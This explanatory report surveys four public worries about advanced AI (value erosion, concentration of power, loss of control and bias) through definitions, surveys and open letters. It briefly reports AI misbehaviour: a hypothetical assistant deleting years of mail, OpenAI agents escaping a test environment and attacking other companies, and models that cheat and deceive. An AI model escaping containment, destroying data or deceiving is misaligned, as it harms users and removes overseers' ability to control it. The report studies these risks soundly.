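# Loss of human values, concentration of wealth and power, loss of control, and bias: the risks of advanced AI named in public discussion

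## The four worries and the vocabulary of AI risk

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does tasks which ordinarily take human intelligence, such as translating a contract or ranking job applications. Older AI programs mostly did one job each. The advanced systems now under debate are general-purpose, so a single system can write text and computer code, make pictures and operate other software. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that governments initiated at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, reports that almost a billion people use such systems for work and learning. People repeatedly raise four worries about the technology: loss of human values, concentration of wealth and power, loss of control, and bias.

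Loss of human values, or value erosion, occurs when using AI weakens or narrows people's own moral and practical judgment, or leads them to hand that judgment over. For example, someone who has quarrelled with a sister asks a chatbot whether to apologise, pastes the answer into a message, and after a year of doing this no longer works out such questions alone. The phrase has several senses, which call for different evidence. Concentration of power is a shift of economic, political or military power to a few people, companies or states. If every shop in a town uses one company's AI service to manage its prices and stock, that company can raise its fee or cut a shop off, and the shopkeepers have no alternative.

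Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop AI systems, whether this happens suddenly or gradually. A small example is an AI assistant that is told to tidy an inbox and deletes ten years of mail before its owner finds out how to stop it. Bias is a systematic difference in how a system treats or serves groups of people, and it is discrimination when the difference is unjustified or unlawful. The standard example is a résumé filter that rejects women more often than equally qualified men.

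This list has no single author, and other lists overlap with it without matching it. Sohl-Dickstein (2023), in *Brain dump on the diversity of AI risk*, put extreme concentration of power and loss of human control among the top fears, along with autonomous weapons and massive job loss, and explicitly did not claim to be the first to have any of these thoughts. The summary list in *18 Risks and Dangers of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, an article on the technology website Built In, includes algorithmic bias, inequality and overreliance, but also deepfakes and market volatility. Experts also revise their lists. Bengio and colleagues covered bias in their 2025 edition but left it out in 2026, when they narrowed their scope to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, so the omission is not evidence that bias has gone away.

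The worries are also much older than present systems. In June 1863 The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by the English writer Samuel Butler. He predicted, at least half in jest, that man would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man". He thought this would happen through dependence, since more people tend machines every day, and if they find that they cannot give the machines up, their servitude has already begun. The mathematician Norbert Wiener took Butler's prediction seriously and explained how it might come true. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he pointed out that an operator who cannot keep pace with a fast machine may not know when to turn it off until too late, and that a machine may pursue a badly chosen goal exactly as specified. His example was a bottle factory whose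 program maximises output until unsalable bottles bankrupt the owner. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, was concerned with which tasks people ought to give computers. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he granted that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, some of them perhaps correct, but held that they "ought not be given such tasks", as Berry quotes him in *The Limits of Computation* (2023). According to Just Tech's summary (*Computer Power and Human Reason*), he based this view on a distinction between deciding, which is computation, and choosing, which takes judgment. Butler and Wiener thus feared loss of control, while Weizenbaum feared something close to value erosion.

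The four worries are different kinds of thing, and much confusion comes from treating them as rivals of the same kind. Bias is a property of decisions, so an auditor can test a single system for it, for example by using records of whom a lender refused and which groups those people belonged to. Loss of control is a relation between people and systems, so inspecting the system alone is not enough to detect it. Software that is under control at one firm may be out of control at another that doesn't watch it. Power concentration is an outcome for society, and the evidence for it lies in ownership, market shares and who can overrule whom. Value erosion is a change in people, so researchers have to study users to find it, ideally the same users before and after they start using AI.

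Solving one of these problems may therefore leave another unsolved, or make it worse. Alignment usually means the degree to which an AI system pursues what its designers or users intend. Bengio and colleagues add that the intentions may be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, and it matters a great deal whose they are. A system that treats all groups alike and does exactly what its owner wants raises no worry about bias and little about control, yet it could give that owner extraordinary power. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, warns in *AI Risk* that if only a few hold material control of AI, the result could be the most severe inequality of wealth and power in history.

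### Hazard, harm and risk

Some ordinary words have narrower meanings in this field. Bengio and colleagues define a hazard as any event or activity with the potential to cause harm, and risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm. Harm is the damage itself. For example, screening applicants with an untested filter is a hazard, and a qualified applicant losing an interview as a result is a harm. The risk depends on how often that happens and how badly it affects the people concerned.

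The simplest way to combine the two quantities is to multiply them:

expected harm = probability × severity

A one-in-ten chance of harming 1,000 people and a one-in-100,000 chance of harming ten million both amount to an expected 100 people harmed. The two risks may not deserve the same attention, because a society can usually absorb and learn from the smaller event but may not get a second chance after the larger one. The probability of the smaller event is also far easier to estimate from experience. Much of the argument between people who stress bias and people who stress loss of control comes from this difference, since there are many recorded cases of bias but none of the worst loss-of-control scenarios.

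Writers also grade harm by scale. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, a classification of large AI risks, call a harm societal-scale when it strikes a whole society, and they include harm to individuals and groups once it is "sufficiently widespread". They attach no number to that phrase. One of their invented stories shows how a small harm grows into a large one:

1. Scientists release a free program that predicts facts about a person from public data, and employers use it to ask whether an applicant is likely to face arrest within a year.
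2. Innocent people who resemble past offenders struggle to find work, and some of them steal to meet basic needs.
3. Police use the same program to set priorities. Unemployment predicts property crime, so it points them towards the unemployed, whom they arrest more often.
4. News of the arrests reaches the program as fresh data, and the same people become harder still to employ.

Although no single rejection in this chain is a disaster, repetition and feedback make the harm societal, so bias can belong on the same list as far more dramatic dangers.

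Catastrophic harm usually means sudden or very large loss of life or damage to society, though there is no agreed threshold. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts such risks by their source, for instance malicious use, or a competitive race in which actors deploy unsafe systems or cede control to them. Existential harm is narrower and means human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Permanence defines it more than the number of deaths, so value lock-in, a state in which one set of values becomes so entrenched that later change is very hard, could on some views qualify even if it killed no one.

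### How developers train a model, and what an agent is

Engineers build a modern AI model as a neural network, a large web of simple calculating units in layers, and let training set the strength of each connection rather than writing out the model's behaviour as a list of instructions. These strengths are numbers called weights. During training, the network receives an example and produces an output, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. The process repeats with each new example. What the model has learned is spread across the weights, which is why even its makers struggle to interpret it.

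To build an AI model, developers first collect and clean an enormous body of text, images or other data. In pre-training, the longest and most expensive stage, the network processes billions or trillions of examples (a language model is mostly trained to predict the next fragment of text). According to Bengio and colleagues, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers prepare the resulting base model for use by training it further on selected examples and applying reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises the rest. The reward sometimes comes from human ratings, and in mathematics and programming it can come from an automatic check of the answer.

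All four worries have some basis in this process. Patterns of past discrimination in the data can pass into the model. Whoever writes the rating instructions influences the moral and political answers that millions of users receive. The reward may be a poor stand-in for what the developer wanted, a problem that Bengio and colleagues call goal misspecification and that Wiener's bottle factory illustrates. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, which keeps the number of builders small. Distillation, the training of a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", partly counters this by spreading capabilities cheaply, even from models whose owners keep the weights private. But it needs a teacher, so it does not advance the frontier on its own.

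Developers turn a model into a product by combining it with other software. ChatGPT, for example, is the system built around the model GPT-5. An AI agent is a system that uses tools to take actions over many steps, rather than only answering questions. Its developers give the model a memory, a web browser or access to a computer, and a program that runs it in a loop. In each cycle, the model forms or revises a plan, takes a step and receives the result, often with little human oversight. Many current models also generate intermediate reasoning in words, called a chain of thought, before they act or answer.

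The risk of losing control depends heavily on whether an AI system only answers questions or also acts. A chatbot's wrong answer has no effect until a person acts on it, but an agent may have sent a payment or deleted a file before anyone looks. This is again Wiener's problem of speed. Bengio and colleagues reserve "loss of control scenario" for a graver case, in which one or more systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. They use "passive loss of control" for the case where people come to rely on AI so heavily for decisions that human control fades without the systems actively undermining it.

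### Accident, misuse and structure

The four worries are about what might go wrong, and analysts use a separate vocabulary for how it comes about. In the 2010s most of them divided AI risks into accidents and misuse. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that this division covers only the last step in the causal chain, and they added a structural perspective.

An accident is harm from a system that behaves in ways nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and crashes. Misuse is a person's unethical use of a system, such as defrauding people with a synthetic voice. Structural risk comes from how AI changes incentives and institutions, without a malicious user or a malfunction. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each state's ability to strike back after an attack. If AI made it easier to track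 submarines and mobile missiles, a state that feared losing them would feel pressure to escalate early in a crisis. War could follow even if every system worked as designed. Zwetsloot and Dafoe left open how plausible this is.

Their test for whether a risk is structural is whether the danger would fall much if one person or company behaved differently. If it would not, they recommend asking what created the dangerous conditions rather than what triggered the harm. This question can be useful even for an apparent accident. After an Uber test car killed someone in 2018, commentators blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors'. Even with a better camera, the engineers would still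 have faced this competition and the pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project.

The Uber case also fits neither of the older terms, "accident" and "misuse", well, because the engineers neither wanted a death nor took proper care to prevent one. Commenters on the forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk) discussed whether this kind of negligence sits somewhere between the two. One of them, Rohin Shah, disagreed that "accident" excuses anyone, since people speak of the Boeing 737 MAX accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought "structural" was the term that suggests nobody in particular was at fault. This is a real drawback of the term, because a company can describe its own choices as market pressure. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's perspective therefore works best as an addition to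 the question of blame, not a replacement for it.

Each of the four worries can arise by more than one of these routes. Bias is often an accident, but an employer could also build it in on purpose. Concentration of power may come from misuse, as when a government uses AI to monitor its critics, or from structure, if AI gives big companies an advantage because of their size. Loss of control may begin with one malfunctioning agent or with many firms automating to keep up with one another. Value erosion looks mostly structural, since it could happen even if every chatbot worked as its maker intended and every user were happy with the answers.

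Bengio and colleagues use "systemic risk" for risks that arise as widespread AI use changes behaviour, organisations and society, a meaning close to that of structural risk. The European Union's AI Act instead uses the term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models, which can include accidents and deliberate attacks.

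## What people say when pollsters ask about AI risks

Pollsters ask about AI risks in two ways. Closed questions give people a list of worries or a rating scale, so they only have to recognise a worry and react to it. Open questions ask people to write whatever comes to mind. The two methods often rank the same worries differently, so a headline about what the public fears most is hard to interpret without knowing what question was asked.

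*How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 5,023 US adults by the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American research organisation. Pew ran the survey from 9 to 15 June 2025, using a panel it recruits by drawing home addresses at random. On a five-point scale, 57% rated AI's risks for society as high or very high, while 25% rated its benefits that way. In a randomly chosen half of the sample, the 1,515 people who had rated the risks high then explained their main reason in their own words. Pew's researchers sorted the replies into categories, and one reply could count towards several.

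Among the 57% of adults who rated the risks high, the largest group, 27%, wrote that AI erodes human abilities and connections. Another 18% named damage to accurate information, 17% loss of human control of AI, and 11% people who use AI for bad purposes such as scams. Multiplying these figures by 0.57 gives the share of all adults, so the leading worry comes to 0.27 × 0.57, or about 15%. The table does the same for some smaller categories from Pew Research Center's (2025) full results.

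| Main reason for rating the risks high | Share of those who rated them high | Approximate share of all US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Eroded human abilities and connections | 27% | 15% |
| Less accurate information | 18% | 10% |
| Human control of AI | 17% | 10% |
| Use for bad purposes | 11% | 6% |
| Job loss | 9% | 5% |
| Inequality | 2% | 1% |
| Distrust of technology companies | 2% | 1% |

Another 26% of adults rated the risks medium, but Pew did not ask them for reasons, so each worry is probably more common than the last column suggests. The sampling error for a group of this size is about three percentage points either way. The gap between the rows for information and control is too small to rank them, but the lead of eroded abilities is too large for sampling error to explain. Refusals create more uncertainty than sampling error does, because the response rate was about 3%, counting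 everyone who declined or dropped out since recruitment. Pew weights the answers by age, education and party, but this cannot fully correct for whatever makes some people willing to join a survey panel.

Most of the leading category consists of the 22% who wrote that AI makes people too dependent, lazy or less inclined to think. Pew Research Center's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* quotes a woman in her thirties who argued that overcoming hardship is "essential to forming our character", which comes close to a worry about value erosion. Far fewer wrote that AI makes people less human (3%) or makes them lose social connection (2%). The public's leading worry therefore overlaps with value erosion but differs from it, because someone who can no longer plan a journey without a chatbot has lost a skill but may hold the same values as before.

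Pew's categories include neither bias nor concentrated power. The nearest are inequality and distrust of technology companies, at 2% each, and distrust of the data behind AI, at 1%. The researchers may have filed a few replies about racist software or monopolies under "Other" (6%), but both themes were probably rare, because Pew kept separate categories for worries that only 1% or 2% of people raised.

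### What changes when people see a list

People endorse many more worries when pollsters list them. In October 2026 ABC News, *The Washington Post* and the polling firm Ipsos asked Americans how much risk the growth of AI carries of various outcomes. According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 65% saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs. The figure was 62% for people losing the ability to make their own decisions, 54% for rising economic inequality, and 33% for human extinction. By comparison, about 1% of adults named inequality in Pew's open answers.

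The sixteen months between the two polls explain little of this gap. Pew has also asked a closed question about whether AI will lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years. According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), 64% expected this in 2024 and 71% in June 2026. The open question was asked between those dates, and only 9% of respondents wrote about jobs. Expecting job losses isn't quite the same as worrying about them, but most of the gap must come from asking people to write their own answer instead of giving them a closed question.

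Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, shows how the form of a question can affect the answer. In *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, he named job loss, including losing his own job, as his main concern, then brought up the film *Terminator*, in which robots kill people. If Pew had asked him for his main reason for concern, he would probably have been counted under job loss. Given a list, he could have marked both job loss and extinction as high risks. A list also picks up worries that people don't recall on the spot, and it may suggest some they had never considered. Open-ended answers are therefore better evidence of what people think of first, while answers chosen from a list are better evidence of what they will accept as a problem.

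The story reported a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. About eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) also put these two findings first. People could call every goal important, so we cannot tell from these similar figures which they would give up if they had to choose. The poll also found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly.

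The wording of the scale affects the results as much as the list does. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reported that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. That is more than double the 33% who saw a high risk of extinction in the ABC poll a few days later. However, Quinnipiac's total combines 38% who were very concerned with 35% who were somewhat concerned, and "potentially" covers even unlikely threats. The 38% is much closer to ABC's figure. The two results are also compatible in principle, because a person may be concerned about extinction while thinking it unlikely.

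### How wording, coding and news change the order

Quinnipiac also asked people which of two risks concerned them more, and 52% picked humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% picked autonomous AI agents doing harm. In Pew's open answers the order was reversed, with control of AI at 17% and bad purposes at 11%. The two polls' categories cover different things, so the reversal doesn't show that Americans changed their minds between 2025 and 2026. Pew counted one man under control of AI who was mostly afraid that society would regulate AI too slowly, which has little to do with rogue agents. It also put deepfakes (realistic fake pictures, video or audio) under accurate information, although many people who make them misuse AI on purpose.

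Such coding decisions can change which worry ranks first. Pew's 17% for control combines "AI taking over" (9%) with "no control over AI" (8%). Listed separately, both would rank below "bad purposes" and no higher than job loss. If the coders had counted excessive dependence under control, control would have ranked first with at least 22%. That would have been defensible, since the *International AI Safety Report* counts heavy reliance on AI as "passive loss of control". One answer that could fit under either dependence or control came from a teacher, who told Pew that AI is slowly taking over children's curiosity and creativity.

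Earlier questions in a survey may also influence people's answers to open questions. In Pew's published list of questions, the request for reasons comes after items on whether people can recognise AI-made pictures, how much control they have over AI in their lives, and whether AI will make people less able to do things on their own. The last of these comes just before the ratings of benefits and risks. These subjects closely match the three most common open answers: information, control and abilities. Pew did not test for this effect, so its size is unknown, but even answers typed into a blank box can be partly prompted.

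The effect of news events is harder to isolate, because a pollster has to ask the same question before and after them. Pew has regularly asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned or more excited. The share answering "more concerned" rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% by the summer of 2023, and has stayed within two points of that since. OpenAI had released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so the rise coincided with the first months in which most people could try a capable chatbot themselves. The overall share was again 52% in June 2026, but among adults under 30 it had risen from 47% to 55% in a year.

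The reasons may have shifted too. When Pew Research Center asked an open question in 2021, people named job losses, privacy, the prospect of AI surpassing human skills and a loss of human connection. In 2025, dependence was the most common answer, while 9% named jobs and 3% named privacy and security. The comparison is rough because the 2021 question went to people who were more concerned than excited, while the 2025 question went to those who rated the risks high. Using chatbots may plausibly have made dependence a more vivid concern, but these surveys cannot show that it did.

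Warnings about rogue AI agents were in the news in September 2026, and pollsters found mixed evidence that they affected public opinion. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported growing alarm in a poll of 18 to 21 September, with 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans calling the risks very serious. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, little changed from March. Both findings can be true if people see AI as a growing danger to society but not to themselves. The ABC poll found such a gap, with 57% calling AI bad for society and 49% calling it bad for them personally. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans were still concerned about jobs and wanted to slow AI development without stopping it.

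The ranking also depends on whom pollsters ask. In 2025 the public and AI experts were both highly concerned about inaccurate information, but the public was more worried than the experts about job loss, according to Pew Research Center's *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*. Americans are also unusually anxious about AI. About half of US adults were more concerned than excited about it, compared with a median of 34% across the 25 countries in a survey reported by Jungco (2025) in *Americans Lead the World in AI Anxiety, Pew Study Shows*. The American figures on awareness of AI and reactions to it came from a June 2025 survey (Pew Research Center, 2025). This comparison between countries measures how worried people are, but doesn't show whether people in other countries would put dependence, jobs or control first.

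### What people notice in a concrete situation

A worry can be too abstract for people to think of unprompted, or even to rate sensibly on a list, so Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) used stories in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*. They recruited 960 Americans through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and randomly assigned each to a scenario about a fictional chatbot called Waso. They invented it so that opinions about a real product such as ChatGPT would not affect the answers.

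The 24 scenarios, many of them drawn from reported incidents, illustrate 12 "failure modes", or recurring ways that AI systems or the people who make and use them go wrong. In one, an owner asks Waso about their dog's diarrhoea, and it recommends euthanasia and lists clinics. In another, a journalist asks Waso to proofread an article about a female chief executive, and it changes all her pronouns to male ones. Eight specialists in responsible AI independently judged which failures the scenarios showed, and the researchers reclassified two scenarios as a result.

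Participants raised what Li and colleagues call a rich array of risks across these situations, whereas earlier research had suggested that many people know of only a narrow set. This gives moderate support to the idea that people name more risks when they have something concrete to think about. However, every participant was given a scenario, so there was no group without one for comparison. The earlier study that Li and colleagues cite for the contrast was about image generators, so the difference could come partly from the technology or the participants. Scenarios can also suggest answers, since someone who has just read that a chatbot produced racist character descriptions may mention racism for that reason.

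Participants in the study were widely aware of failures they could see in an AI's answer, such as made-up facts, but often unaware of those that begin with developers' choices, such as how a company collects and uses data. This may help explain why people so rarely mention bias when answering open-ended questions, since a rejected job applicant sees only their own rejection and not the pattern across many applicants.

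More detailed questions do not always produce more alarm. Li and colleagues describe a study by Tolsdorf and colleagues, who based a questionnaire about chatbot risks on a well-known academic classification. Participants thought most of the risks were unlikely, except for unhelpful answers and misinformation. A poll that asked only about concern would not have shown which risks people considered likely.

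### Which of the four worries people raise themselves

People express concern that AI will erode human abilities whether or not pollsters ask about it. In Kennedy and colleagues' closed questions, 51% were extremely or very concerned that people will get worse at doing things on their own. 53% expected AI to make people worse at thinking creatively, and 40% expected it to make them worse at making difficult decisions. In the ABC poll, majorities of both Democrats (68%) and Republicans (55%) saw a high risk that people will lose the ability to make decisions without AI.

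Fewer people also mention loss of control without being prompted, and what they mean by it ranges from weak regulation to machines taking over. Support for keeping AI under human control is so widespread that it is little help in telling which of these concerns people have in mind.

How many people worry about concentration of wealth and power depends much more on the pollster's prompt and on respondents' politics. Asked about the risks on ABC's list, 66% of Democrats but only 36% of Republicans saw a high risk of greater inequality. Worry about concentrated power shows up mainly as distrust. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. But distrust is weak evidence of that worry, since people may think executives are dishonest without thinking they are too powerful.

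Bias is the worry people are least likely to raise unprompted. Li and colleagues note that earlier studies focused on bias found widespread concern about unfair outcomes, and Pew's questions about particular uses of AI got mixed answers. Some 57% would feel more negative about applying for a loan if AI decided the outcome, which could reflect a fear of discrimination or a wish to deal with a person. Yet 61% thought AI should play at least a small role in identifying criminal suspects, where a biased system could do serious harm.

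## The open letters on AI and the dispute over which risks come first

Bias, which people seldom raise unprompted in surveys, is also missing from most of the prominent open letters that AI researchers and executives have signed since 2023. A dispute over this began within days of the first letter. Some researchers thought warnings about future machines drew attention away from people AI was already harming, while others thought society had to prepare for the worst harms before they arrived.

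### The pause letter and the reply to it

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published the first letter in March 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model, the same month. The letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), asked all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. During the pause, developers and outside experts would write shared safety rules for independent auditors to enforce. The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of very large computing facilities, watermarks to identify synthetic media, and legal liability for harm that AI causes.

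The letter's supporters included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. The institute's page shows 31,810 signatures. Some early signatures were fake, including that of the Chinese president Xi Jinping, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. The institute then began to verify names.

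The letter is mostly about loss of control. The signatories asked whether we should "risk loss of control of our civilization", and also raised propaganda and the automation of fulfilling jobs. They addressed concentration of power in one sentence, writing that such decisions should not be left to "unelected tech leaders". They wrote nothing about bias, and the eight qualities they wanted in AI systems include accuracy and loyalty but not fairness. Yet the first paper in the letter's footnotes is "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 critique of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. "Stochastic parrots" is their term for programs that string words together by probability, without understanding.

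All four objected to the letter that cited them. Their reply, published by the DAIR Institute (2023) on 31 March, listed three harms already under way: companies' exploitation of workers and massive taking of data, the spread of synthetic media, which reproduces "systems of oppression", and the concentration of power in a few hands, which worsens inequality. The second harm includes bias, in a broader sense than a difference in error rates between groups. They asked for laws requiring companies to label synthetic media, disclose their training data and model designs, and take responsibility for their products' outputs.

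The four rejected the worry about loss of control altogether. They argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" credits software with agency and so shifts responsibility from the companies to the machine. They blamed longtermism, a school of thought that gives great moral weight to the distant future, for directing attention to hypothetical dangers. Mitchell said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

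Their reply overstates the contrast when it says that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms, because the letter mentioned propaganda and asked for liability. Both groups also supported watermarks and opposed leaving the decisions to technology executives. They disagreed about whether the future abilities of machines belong in the argument at all, and about who should take part in it. The reply argued that migrants facing automated border controls, gig workers, and people who develop post-traumatic stress from filtering the output of AI systems should have a say.

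### From a sentence on extinction to a ban on superintelligence

Two months later, the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence declaring that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported more than 350 signatories on the first day. They included the heads of three leading developers (Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic), as well as Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of neural networks. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that leaders from Meta had not signed.

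None of the four worries appears in that sentence. Extinction could follow from loss of control or from someone using AI to build a weapon, so people who disagreed about the cause could still sign. They didn't have to agree on a remedy either, because the text contains no specific policy. In the press release, the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, named misinformation and disempowerment among the immediate risks that also needed attention, but the signed statement mentions neither.

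The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute released on 22 October 2025, is almost as short and far more demanding. The signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, defined as AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks, until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it can be developed safely and controllably. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) counted more than 700 signatories at the launch, and the Future of Life Institute has since counted over 134,000.

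The signatories came from a wider range of backgrounds than before. Hinton and Bengio signed again, joined by the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the evangelical leader Walter Kim and Paolo Benanti, a papal adviser on AI. The range of worries was wider too. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), listed economic displacement, disempowerment, lost civil liberties and the erosion of dignity and human control before extinction, but its list did not include discrimination.

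### Appeals from inside the companies

In 2026 people who build the most advanced systems began to ask for a slowdown themselves. *Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and attacked other companies. The web page of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) counts 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies as signatories, and Willison (2026) gave the number as 1,324 a few days later. They included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Meta's leadership, absent before, was represented this time by Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao.

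The employees warned that their companies might be close to automating AI research, after which progress could outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing that progress. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out that they were asking for a way to slow progress, not to halt it. Of the four risks covered in this report, the statement mentions only loss of control. It does not mention extinction.

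The employees attributed the danger to competition, since every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) likened this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. In Zwetsloot and Dafoe's terms, the risk is structural. The 2023 reply had described the same race as a set of decisions that companies make for profit, not as inevitable. The two descriptions are compatible, because one company's restraint may change little while its rivals carry on, but a law that binds them all changes what each can gain by racing. Both the employees and the 2023 reply favored government action.

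On 4 September the lead sponsors of three state laws on AI safety urged the companies to coordinate among themselves, in an open letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026). Eight days later came the essay by the head of Anthropic. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, listed the risks as loss of control, misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. He proposed three steps:

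1. Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators the same continuing access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law would otherwise stand in the way.
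3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, and take seriously how hard it is to verify that the other side complies.

Amodei also explained why he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023. Models could not yet act coherently as agents, so he doubted that developers could have used the time well. He said studying their alignment then would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models do cheat and deceive, which gives researchers something to study, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

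Altman and Musk backed Amodei within days. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, described less favorable reactions, from "marketing ploy" to the view that pacing was nowhere near enough. In November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned his plan into principles for legislation, including mandatory risk assessments, audits, and speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still considered a complete stop neither feasible nor desirable. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that a company that races to build superintelligence while setting a safety example is still racing, and that its example is "woefully inadequate".

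The table compares the texts. "Touched on" means that a worry comes up in passing or in a related form.

| Text | Loss of human values | Concentration of power | Loss of control | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | No | Touched on | Named | No |
| Reply to it, March 2023 | Touched on (uncritical trust in AI) | Named | Rejected | Named, as oppression |
| Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | No | No | Implied by extinction | No |
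| Statement on Superintelligence and press release, October 2025 | Touched on (dignity) | Touched on (disempowerment) | Named | No |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | No | No | Named | No |
| Amodei's opening argument, September 2026 | No | Touched on (authoritarian states) | Named | No |

A blank in this table is weak evidence of what the signatories care about. People who draft an open letter leave out whatever might deter others from signing, and an author can address a subject elsewhere. Amodei, for example, had supported laws to protect civil liberties from abuse of AI within democracies in an essay that SiliconANGLE (2026) covered in January. But the omissions still affect what journalists and politicians take to be the experts' message, and the critics object to this.

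### The case that extinction talk distracts, and the case against

The distraction argument is that attention is scarce, so a minister who spends a week at a summit on runaway AI cannot spend that week on welfare software that wrongly cuts off payments. Soon after the extinction statement, a *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", as quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, a paper that answers it. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords also held that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers, although the Lords did not rule catastrophe out. That paper also criticises both camps for paying too little attention to poorer countries, where misinformation had done damage (in Kenya, for instance) before chatbots arrived.

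Critics also suspect that the warnings are good for business. The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) asked in its headline whether the statement was a marketing ploy. The question is reasonable, because warning that a product could cause extinction also implies that it is powerful. Amodei's essay raised similar doubts because Anthropic had already filed a draft prospectus for a possible share offering, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted. A self-interested warning can still be correct, and commercial motives explain some letters much better than others. The 2025 statement would forbid what these companies are trying to build, and the Future of Life Institute's list of prominent signatories mentioned researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind but not the heads of those companies.

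People on the other side of the dispute reply that some harms leave no time to prepare once they begin. Hendrycks pointed out that the public was not thinking about pandemics before COVID-19. Another reply is that present and future harms are connected. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) proposed ways in which existing AI systems could raise existential risks from other sources, even without superintelligence. For example, AI-made falsehoods, a present harm, could make a catastrophe more likely by weakening a government's response to a pandemic.

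*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, breaks down the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms into steps that can fail separately. Even if hype and investment in AI have grown, talk of extinction may not be the cause, because the success of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the alarm. The growth also may not take anything away from work on present harms. The claim is strongest where executives resist regulation and promote self-regulation instead, which could well be a distraction, according to the paper.

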